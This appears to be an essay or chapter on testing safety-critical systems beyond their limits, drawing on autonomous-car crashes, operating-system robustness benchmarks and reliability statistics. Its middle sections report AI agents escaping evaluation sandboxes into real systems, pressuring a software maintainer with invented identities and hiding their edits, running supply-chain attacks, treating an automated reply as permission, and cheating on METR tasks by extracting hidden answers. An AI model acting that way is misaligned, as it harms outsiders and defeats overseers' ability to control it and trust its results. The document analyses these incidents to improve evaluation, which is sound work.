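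This safeguard failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Nobody was running an edge test, but difficult situations also arise unplanned on public roads. In this case, a pedestrian was crossing away from a crosswalk.

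The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB's findings in Bus & Motorcoach News. The operator was looking down at a video on her phone, according to Fortune (2019). She had been operating the car for about 19 minutes. The Volvo's own emergency braking was off because Uber's system disabled it whenever the computer was driving.

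Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one, while its competitor Cruise used two. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests there was enough time to avoid the crash.

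People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, so a missed mistake is not only the operator's fault. Muir and Moray's participants monitored the automation less when they trusted it more. As an invented example, suppose a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 km and an attentive operator misses one mistake in a hundred. The car will crash about once every million kilometres. If the operator starts watching videos and misses half of the mistakes, the same car will crash about once every 20,000 km.

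Now suppose engineers improve the software until it makes a mistake only every 100,000 km, but the operator, who almost never has to intervene, misses half of the mistakes. The car will crash every 200,000 km, five times as often as the worse car with the attentive operator. A test programme can therefore become more dangerous as the system improves. A second person in the car helps, but less than multiplying the two people's miss rates would suggest, because both may stop paying attention on the same uneventful drive. Developers also need to test the operators' attention, for example by using a camera to measure how often they look away and ending a drive when they do.

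### AI agents that reached real systems

Evaluators who test whether an AI model can break into computers rely mainly on containment. They give the model a fictional target on a network supposed to have no outside connection. They often switch off the safeguards that block misuse in the public product, because those safeguards would hide what the model can do. If the isolation fails, there may be little else to protect outsiders.

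In July 2026, two leading developers disclosed that this had happened. OpenAI reported that several of its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that the incident prompted Anthropic to review its own tests.

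*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six evaluation runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of the disclosure had not noticed anything.

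With six such runs in 141,006, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had only about a 4% chance of finding any of them. Spot checks are therefore a poor substitute for monitoring the tests automatically as they run and checking every route to the internet before they start. Anthropic acknowledges that either measure could have helped.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was probably in a real system and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, though Anthropic says even it went further than it should have. Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better but warns that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison. A model's own restraint is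 not an independent means of recovery, because it is part of what the evaluators are testing. The evaluators had also weakened that restraint by giving the models false information about where they were.

Anthropic attributes the incidents more to faulty test arrangements than to the models' values. Anthropic sells the models and benefits from this explanation, which is a good reason for the outside review it was arranging with METR. Which explanation is right matters less for containing the models than for judging them, because an isolated network has to keep a model inside regardless of why it might leave.

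Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised to monitor transcripts continuously and check outside suppliers more strictly, and it now argues that test environments increasingly need the same security as any other system its models run in. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also lists organisational changes and a temporary halt in AI training. Anthropic's August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes the halt more narrowly, as a pause of several weeks in higher-risk training environments. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

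Anthropic also suggests that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. This would be an easy improvement, but it cannot replace closing the connection, because evaluators test these models partly to find out whether they follow instructions.

### People who never agreed to the test

Test pilots know the risks and accept them, but Elaine Herzberg did not know she was part of a test, and neither did the three organisations whose systems Claude entered. People disagree about whether developers may put others at risk without their knowledge.

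Supporters of public-road testing point to the harm that automation might prevent. The NTSB testified to the US Senate that 36,560 people died on American roads in 2018 and that human error played a part in the large majority of crashes. If automated cars would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, introducing them a month sooner would save about 300 lives. Supporters can add that learner drivers also practice on public roads without asking pedestrians for permission, and that elected governments, including Arizona's, have allowed these tests on the public's behalf.

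Opponents reply that a company is not entitled to risk someone's life without their consent in order to benefit future road users, especially when it expects to profit. In medical research, participants normally have to consent even if a study could save thousands of others. The comparison with learner drivers is imperfect because a learner has to meet the state's conditions, whereas Uber largely set its own. A government permit is some evidence of public consent, but only if the government knows what it is permitting.

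The calculation of lives saved is weak because it attributes the whole benefit of earlier deployment to testing. It should compare a risky test with a safer one that would teach the developer nearly as much. A second operator in Uber's car would have cost the company a salary without reducing what it learned. The expected benefits of automated driving could justify some risk to pedestrians, but not a risk that the developer could have removed cheaply.

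Individual consent is impossible on a public street, so the practical disagreement is about what should replace it. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that the regulator, NHTSA, require developers testing on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, which was voluntary at the time. NHTSA (2020) quotes the recommendation in its reply. A mandatory assessment would at least show regulators whether a company had a safety plan, although a company assessing itself has an obvious interest in the result. American rules for research on emergency patients, who often cannot consent, go further and require researchers to consult the community and publish their plans beforehand.

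Exposing outsiders to risk is much harder to justify in cyber evaluations than in tests of automated cars. The cars must eventually drive among real pedestrians, because no track reproduces everything that people do on a street. But an evaluator who wants to see a model attack a real company's systems can get a company's consent, as security testers routinely do, and agree in advance on which machines the model may touch and who can disconnect it.

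## Judging what the system does outside its limits

Once evaluators can run a test safely, they still have to decide whether the system passed. Inside the operating envelope, the specification usually settles this. But suppose a maker specifies a lane-keeping assistant for rain up to 2.5 mm an hour, and the car drifts out of its lane when an evaluator tests it in 15 mm an hour. The maker can fairly reply that it never promised lane keeping in such rain, but a driver whose car drifts into the next lane will still think the assistant failed.

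If evaluators accepted the maker's reply, any behaviour outside the operating limits would be acceptable, so the system could not pass or fail a test there. If they rejected it, they would be blaming the system for not doing something it was never designed to do. They can avoid both problems by judging how the system stops doing its task instead of whether it completes it.

### What evaluators can still require

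| Requirement | Lane-keeping assistant in a downpour | Agent that rebooks airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that it has passed a limit | Detects that the camera has lost the lane lines | Detects that a request matches no permitted transaction |
| Warn in time | Alerts the driver while there is still room to steer | Tells the passenger before the flight leaves |
| Degrade gradually | Slows down as visibility gets worse | Stops issuing refunds but still answers questions |
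| Reach a safe state | Hands over, or stops where stopping is safe | Leaves the original booking intact |
| Not fail silently | Never shows that it is working while it follows a tar seam | Never reports a booking that it did not make |
| Stay within its authority | Lets the driver override the steering | Does not borrow a supervisor's login to exceed the refund limit |
| Recover | Engages again only when the lines are visible | Resumes without booking the passenger twice |

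Detecting the limit is often the hardest requirement to meet, because the system has to do it with the same sensors and software that have reached that limit. On flight 888T, two frozen sensors gave matching readings, and the aircraft's monitoring did not warn the crew.

The requirements can also conflict. A car that warns at the first drop of rain will always warn in time, but its driver will soon ignore the warnings. Gradual degradation can hide a problem from the person who is supposed to take over. For example, an autopilot can hold an aircraft level while ice builds up on the wings, then disconnect when it can no longer compensate, leaving the pilots with an aircraft already close to stalling. Evaluators therefore need to record what the operator could see at each moment, as well as what the system did.

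### Ballista and the CRASH scale

In the 1990s, Koopman and others at Carnegie Mellon University found a way to score how operating systems behave outside their limits without knowing much about what each function was for. Programs call operating system functions to do jobs such as opening a file or setting a timer. A program can also make invalid calls, such as a request to write to a file it has already closed. A robust function then returns an error code, which the program can handle.

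The team's test tool, Ballista, built its invalid inputs from lists of awkward values that the testers prepared for each data type. An integer might be zero, minus one or the largest number the computer can store, and a file might be closed, deleted or read-only. Ballista then combined these values, so a function that takes a file, a piece of text and a length, with ten values for each, has 1,000 possible tests. Because many functions use the same few types, the testers didn't have to write separate tests for each function.

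Koopman, Sung and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, defined a scale for grading the results. Its five levels spell CRASH.

| Level | What happens after the invalid call |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole operating system crashes, along with every other program |
| Restart | The function never returns, so someone has to kill the program and restart it |
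| Abort | The program stops abnormally |
| Silent | The function reports success although it could not do what the program asked |
| Hindering | The function reports an error, but the wrong one |

Ballista tested 233 functions on ten systems that followed POSIX, a standard for Unix-like operating systems. Between 42% and 63% of the functions had robustness problems, depending on the system. The normalised failure rate, which averages the failure rates of the individual functions so that each counts equally, was between 10% and 23%. For example, if one function fails 300 of 1,000 tests and another fails none of ten, the normalised rate is 15%, whereas pooling all the tests gives about 30%.

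Later tests found more severe failures. *The exception handling effectiveness of POSIX operating systems* (Koopman and DeVale, 2000) tested 15 systems and identified ways to crash some of them with a single call. *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API* (Shelton, Koopman and DeVale, 2000) ran more than two million tests on six versions of Windows and found that a single call could also crash Windows 95, Windows 98 and Windows CE. None of these percentages is a failure rate in ordinary use, because working programs seldom send so much invalid input.

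The order of the scale is debatable. It ranks an abort as more severe than a silent failure, but someone will notice within minutes if a payroll program aborts, while one that silently loses a record may underpay an employee for months. In flight-control software, an abort could easily be worse. The severity of a failure depends on what the program was doing, which Ballista leaves out by design.

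Silent failures are also the hardest to count. A test program can detect a crash, a hang or an abort even if the tester doesn't know what the function should have done. To identify a silent failure, the tester has to know that the call could not have succeeded, and some of the 1,000 combinations may be legitimate. For instance, writing zero characters from a missing piece of text might reasonably succeed. This is the oracle problem again, and nobody can work out the correct result by hand for each of millions of tests.

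Running the same test on several systems can reveal some silent failures. If nine return an error and one reports success, the tenth has probably failed silently. But this misses any mistake that all the programmers made. A count of only the visible failures is therefore a lower bound on the total, and software that replaces aborts with silent failures will appear to improve.

### When the fallback is the hazard

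On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The fallback for a side impact was to pull over, so the car started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

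Pulling over is sensible after a scrape, since a car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. This fallback could have passed a test that checked only whether the car had left traffic and stopped. Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software to keep them in place after some collisions. But staying put would be wrong on a railway crossing. A better criterion would include what the car must establish before it moves. After hitting a person, it should not move until it has located them, and if its perception system may have failed, the fallback should not rely on it.

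A fallback that works for one car can fail when many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, said its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to the company. But requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

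This can happen within minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive four, so each car gets an answer almost at once. If a power cut raises the number to 40 a minute, the queue grows by 30 cars a minute. After five minutes, 150 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another 15 minutes. An evaluator who tested a single car at a dark signal would see it stop, ask the staff and drive on correctly. To find the problem, the evaluator would have to test the whole fleet together with its staff, at least in simulation.

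Regulators have approached fallbacks in different ways. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, sets out a sequence. At a limit, the system must ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it must slow the car to a stop with a "minimum risk manoeuvre". Except in a severe failure, this may begin no sooner than ten seconds after the request, and the system should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, or 36.1 m/s, the distance covered is

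36.1 × 10 + 36.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 361 + 163 = 524 metres.

The system therefore has to keep the car under control for about half a kilometre after it requests help, so it has to make the request before the camera can no longer detect the road.

Germany's 2021 law on driverless vehicles requires a car in difficulty to stop in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. It also requires a human technical supervisor. The law leaves more room for judgement than the UN sequence, so it is better suited to a case like Cruise's but harder to test. California has dealt with fleets more directly. Since July 2026, emergency officials there have been able to declare an area off limits, and a driverless-car company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation that would cover driverless cars and rely more on each maker's documented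 argument for safety than on a fixed manoeuvre.

### Agents that exceed their authority

AI agents seldom have anything like a minimum risk manoeuvre. When an agent cannot finish a task by permitted means, the nearest equivalent is to stop and report the problem. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that did not do this. AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, it gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. It had deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents did not need to escape from the test environment.

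In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code, and edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

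Ten runs in 122 is about 8%. The runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them, so one bad run may have led to others. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the 95% interval for independent runs, which is roughly 4.5% to 14.4%.

The average also combines very different results from different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. The total of 19 also depends on how the evaluators count, since AISI traces most of the actions to a single sustained line of activity by one agent.

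Whether the agents exceeded their authority depends on what they were allowed to do. According to OpenAI, AISI meant the agents to attack only the simulated networks, and the prompt named those networks, but nobody told the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. These problems with the instructions make the result weaker evidence about how the models would behave with clear ones. But AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so the problems don't fully explain it. Downloading a tool could easily have been permitted, but a competent human contractor would know not to deceive strangers even if no written rule forbade it.

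AISI then used the incident to design a new test of how often a model carries out a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. The test ran in simulation, again with the filters off. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed local systems. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation.

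Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An evaluator would rank Astra last of the three by completed attacks but first by requests for permission. In real use, a person might have refused. Repeating the test with a clear refusal, a vague answer and no answer would show how well the requests work as a safeguard.

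OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking, and OpenAI describes Astra as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in OpenAI's test Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI has an interest in its new model looking better than the old one, but both results could be correct. Lim and Neo also found that the worst-behaved model changed with the situation. AISI's result makes it hard to defend a general claim that Astra stays within limits better than Sol, though this may well be true of the tasks in OpenAI's test.

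### How METR's scoring rule changed the result

Agents can also break the rules in ways that raise their scores. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), AISI counts a model as cheating if it pursues the goal of a task by doing something that is outside the permitted scope or that the rules expressly forbid. Every model AISI tested for cheating attempted it at least sometimes, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 12.6%. METR's (2026) definition includes exploiting bugs in the test environment to improve the result. An agent that exploits a bug nobody had thought to prohibit is cheating by METR's definition but arguably not by AISI's, so the two organisations' rates are not directly comparable.

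METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and the time-horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

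| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

The same attempts can give very different results depending on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It solves six honestly, fails six and cheats on eight. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 6/20, or 30%, and tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 14/20, or 70%, and they are well within it. If the eight cheating attempts are excluded, the rate is 6/12, or 50%, and the tasks are exactly at the horizon.

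Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but may underestimate its ability, since a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model can get its work past the grader. Discarding the cheating attempts would be fair if the model cheated at random, but it removed all of METR's data for several informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about the same as the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, but this comparison makes sense only under the standard rule.

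METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. For someone who has to depend on the model, cheating is worse than an honest failure because the result looks correct. Even METR's standard rule is therefore too generous for judging dependability, since a model that fakes the answer scores zero, the same as one that admits it is stuck. The cheating rate should be reported separately.

Because Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, and OpenAI detected and reported incidents of it, METR also thinks that OpenAI would probably notice something worse. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to hide it. Ballista's silent failures present the same difficulty, since a lower count can mean fewer failures or only fewer visible ones. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR states that it did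 not change its conclusions as a result.

### Measuring reliability separately from success

A single success rate leaves out most of what an operator would want to know about an agent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes twelve measures in four groups. Consistency is whether repeated runs of the same task produce similar results, and robustness is whether performance holds up when tools fail or someone rewords the instructions. Predictability is whether the agent's confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

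Their measure of outcome consistency shows how this differs from success. If an agent succeeds in a fraction *p* of the runs of one task, its consistency on that task is

*C* = (2*p* − 1)².

They ran each task five times. Five successes give *C* = 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails at a task is consistent. If one agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and always fails at the rest, and another has a 50% chance of success on every task, both succeed half the time. But the first scores 1 for consistency, while the second averages only 0.2 over five runs. An operator can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but not which to give the second.

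Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, the latest including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. One set of 165 tasks involved web browsing and files, and another set simulated airline customer service. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, though it improved more on the customer service tasks. Consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

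The researchers also used fault injection, making tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models coped well, but some did noticeably worse when only the wording of the instructions changed. Testing agents like machines, with dramatic failures and severe conditions, can therefore miss problems caused by small changes in wording. For example, an agent may handle a broken connection but fail because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

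The predictability results help show whether agents notice their limits. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their average success rate than earlier models' was. On the browsing tasks, however, they were no better than earlier models at distinguishing when they were right from when they were wrong, and some of the newest were worse. Without this ability, an agent can't tell which particular task it should stop on. The agents also rated their confidence after finishing each task, but a fallback requires a warning before the agent has sent the refund.

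The safety score is harder to accept. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks and one that commits a minor violation in 4% both score 0.99, though most people would much prefer the second. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall average because averages hide rare disasters, but the safety score is also an average and has the same problem. Their table of violations by severity is more useful.

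### Judges who disagree and criteria written afterwards

A person or a model has to judge what counts as a violation. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model and list that among their study's limitations. Answer keys can be wrong too. Of the 50 original airline tasks, 24 contained errors, so the researchers used only the other 26 in their main analysis. An agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the key is wrong, and the agents appeared much better calibrated on the corrected set than on the original.

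AI judges may also trust an agent's reasoning too readily. METR used AI models to help analyse what OpenAI's agents had done in the attack on Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, says in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that this analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the agents' own reasoning. Evaluators could show the judge only the actions, but the reasoning is sometimes the only evidence of whether an agent knew that it was breaking a rule. It may be better to use two judges, one that sees the reasoning and one that does not.

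Two judges can seem to agree more than they do when failures are rare. Suppose each flags 10 of 100 runs as violations, and they agree on five of those. They give the same verdict on 90 runs, which sounds good. But if each had flagged 10 runs at random, they would still have agreed on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

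where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The violation rate is 5% if both judges have to agree and 15% if either verdict is enough. An evaluator who publishes only one of these has made a threefold choice on the reader's behalf.

The choice of criteria is easiest to abuse when evaluators make it after seeing the results. A developer whose model misbehaved can decide that the instructions were ambiguous and drop the run, and a critic can search the transcripts until something looks sinister. Both may be acting honestly, because several criteria are nearly always reasonable outside the system's normal limits, and the convenient one will seem the most reasonable. Evaluators can prevent this by writing the criteria down beforehand, as test-flight teams do with abort criteria. METR had a standard rule for cheating before it tested Sol and also published the alternatives, so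 readers know that it did not pick the 11.3-hour figure after seeing the results.

However, evaluators cannot write a criterion for behaviour they have not imagined. AISI did not tell its agents to avoid deceiving outsiders because it had not been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. AISI rightly reported the July incident as a discovery, even though no criterion covered it, and then tested for the behaviour in new runs in September. The September percentages are better evidence of how the models compare, because by then AISI knew what it was looking for. AISI is also checking its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Old transcripts can show whether the behaviour is new, provided that the evaluators say which criteria they wrote after the runs and report every transcript they checked, including those where they found nothing.

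## From test results to an estimate of failure in use

Once evaluators agree on what counts as a failure, zero is the easiest failure count to misread. Suppose an agent that rebooks airline passengers handles 300 test requests without a mistake. It could still fail once in a thousand requests on average, because an agent with that failure rate has a 74% chance of handling 300 requests correctly.

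### What a clean record shows

If an agent fails each request independently with probability *p*, its chance of handling *n* requests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Evaluators usually reject any value of *p* that would make the clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln 0.05 / *n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After 300 requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per request is just under 1%. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) also lists 300 failure-free trials for this bound, and 460 for 99% confidence. If one request fails, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of requests, so the evaluator would need roughly 474 requests to claim 1%.

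Ladkin and Littlewood explain 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the software meets the requirement. Strictly, it means that an agent with a failure probability of 1% or more would fail at least once in 95% of such tests. To estimate the chance that this particular agent is good enough, the evaluator also needs a view of the agent formed before the test.

The bound is a useful check on small samples. In AISI's July test, five of the seven models took no unsanctioned action in 44 runs combined. Even if the runs were independent and the five models behaved identically, the bound would still be 6.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs, or 2.9%, so the clean runs do not show that those five models behave any better than it does.

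The calculation also assumes that the evaluator notices every failure and that the trials resemble real use. Silent failures make the first assumption doubtful. On the second, Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in use must have exactly the same distribution as those in the record, and that "very similar" isn't enough. For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode that stops its normal function and is switched on by a particular combination of inputs. That combination may never occur in the operating record, but if it sometimes occurs at a new customer's plant, the software will sometimes fail there, however long the record is.

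No car or agent could meet this condition exactly, but a small mismatch does little harm to a modest claim. Suppose a fraction *d* of real requests are of kinds the test never included, and the rest resemble the test. At worst the agent fails all the unfamiliar ones, so after *n* clean trials its failure probability is at most about 3/*n* + *d*. With 300 clean trials and *d* = 0.1%, the bound rises only from 1% to 1.1%. But a claimed failure probability of one in a billion would be unsupported if even one request in a million were unfamiliar, because *d* alone would be a thousand times the claimed figure.

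Repairing a fault may introduce a worse one, and the trials run before the repair provide no evidence about it. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) therefore recommends treating repaired software as a new program and counting only the trials since the last fix. For example, if an evaluator finds a failure on trial 290 and has it repaired, the count restarts at zero.

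### Requirements beyond the reach of testing

Three hundred trials are affordable, but 1% is far too high for an aircraft's flight controls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is

10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours,

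or about 1.1 million years. A single unit would have to run that long, on average, to produce one failure, and 10,000 units running together would still need 114 years. One failure is also too few for a precise estimate. By the 3/*n* rule, a 95% bound would take about 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without any failures.

One way to try to show that a program meets a reliability requirement is to repair faults and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experiment in which removing six bugs cut a program's failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. They fitted a trend and found that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

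Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because testing tends to find the frequent faults first. Littlewood cites a study of IBM systems in which about a third of the faults would each have caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Deliberate edge tests can find such faults much sooner, but repairing one barely lowers the overall failure rate, so a long list of repaired edge cases is not, by itself, evidence of a large improvement.

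### How far robotaxi mileage has come

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to automated cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 mph. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, researchers would need to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles.

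By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is close to Kalra and Paddock's first figure, but their calculation assumes no deaths. At the 2013 national rate, one would expect about three deaths in that distance. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a 20% chance of at most one death, so even a low count could be luck. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics.

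The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger because they are more common. Waymo reports 95% (55) fewer crashes with serious injury or death than it estimates human drivers would have had on similar roads, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.03 crashes per million miles, still far below the human rate of 0.21. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot obtain the police report, so the count could miss a few, but not enough to explain the gap.

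Waymo did this analysis itself, so independent work matters. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared federal crash reports on automated cars with police records for human drivers. They removed duplicates and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, which left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That was 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers had, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by IIHS, the insurers' institute that published the study. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where there were few data.

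These results apply to the places and conditions where the cars have driven. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* reports Waymo's caution that its service areas have practically no snow and that it could not adjust for the time of day. The mileage also goes back to 2019, and a fleet's software changes over seven years. Under Littlewood's rule, most of those miles would not count towards the current version. That seems too strict when successive versions share most of their design and each has done well, but adding up all the miles as if a single version had driven them is too generous.

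Lorenzo Strigini, a software dependability specialist quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), defends Kalra and Paddock's conclusion for cases where accident-free distance is the only evidence and neither the car nor the way people use it changes. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Koopman argues that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations and play down edge cases. A car can have an excellent average and still handle some rare situation very badly, so an evaluator has to consider that situation separately to find out how much it matters.

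### Why edge results need weights

The probability that a system fails on a randomly chosen occasion is the sum, over all situations, of how often each occurs times how often the system fails in it:

*P* = *f*₁*p*₁ + *f*₂*p*₂ + … + *f*ₖ*p*ₖ.

Here *f* is a situation's share of real use and *p* is the probability of failure in that situation. The shares together make up the operational profile.

Suppose, as an invented case, that a lane-keeping assistant fails on one routine drive in a million but on one edge drive in a hundred, and that 0.1% of drives are edge drives. The total is

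0.999 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.001 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one failure in 91,000 drives. An evaluator who reported only the edge tests would overstate this about 900 times, and one who reported only routine driving would understate it 11 times. The edge drives are one in a thousand but cause about 91% of the failures.

| Share of edge drives | Total failure probability | Failures that occur on edge drives |
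|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 99% |

The assistant is the same in every row, but a driver in a rainy region (third row) could face 50 times the risk of a driver in a dry region (first row). Further edge tests would not narrow this range, because it comes from differences in weather and roads. Evaluators therefore have to measure the shares as carefully as they test the car, which is hard for rare situations. If they find ten edge drives among 10,000 recorded drives, the true share could easily be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, which puts the total between about 6 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵.

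A fleet would need about 300,000 ordinary drives to meet 300 edge situations, but an evaluator can stage 300 in a few weeks. If the assistant passes them all, its probability of failure in an edge situation is below about 1%, and by the formula, edge drives add at most 10⁻⁵ to the total failure probability. The evaluator still needs evidence about routine driving, but a system already in use produces plenty of it every day.

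For AI agents, nobody has a reliable profile of how often each kind of situation arises in use. Claude models reached real systems in six of Anthropic's 141,006 cyber evaluation runs, or about 0.004%. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, because few customers regularly ask an agent to break into computers. It could also be higher for a customer whose work creates the same confusion about what is real. Without a profile, an evaluator can't turn the six runs into an estimate of failure in use.

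### Importance sampling

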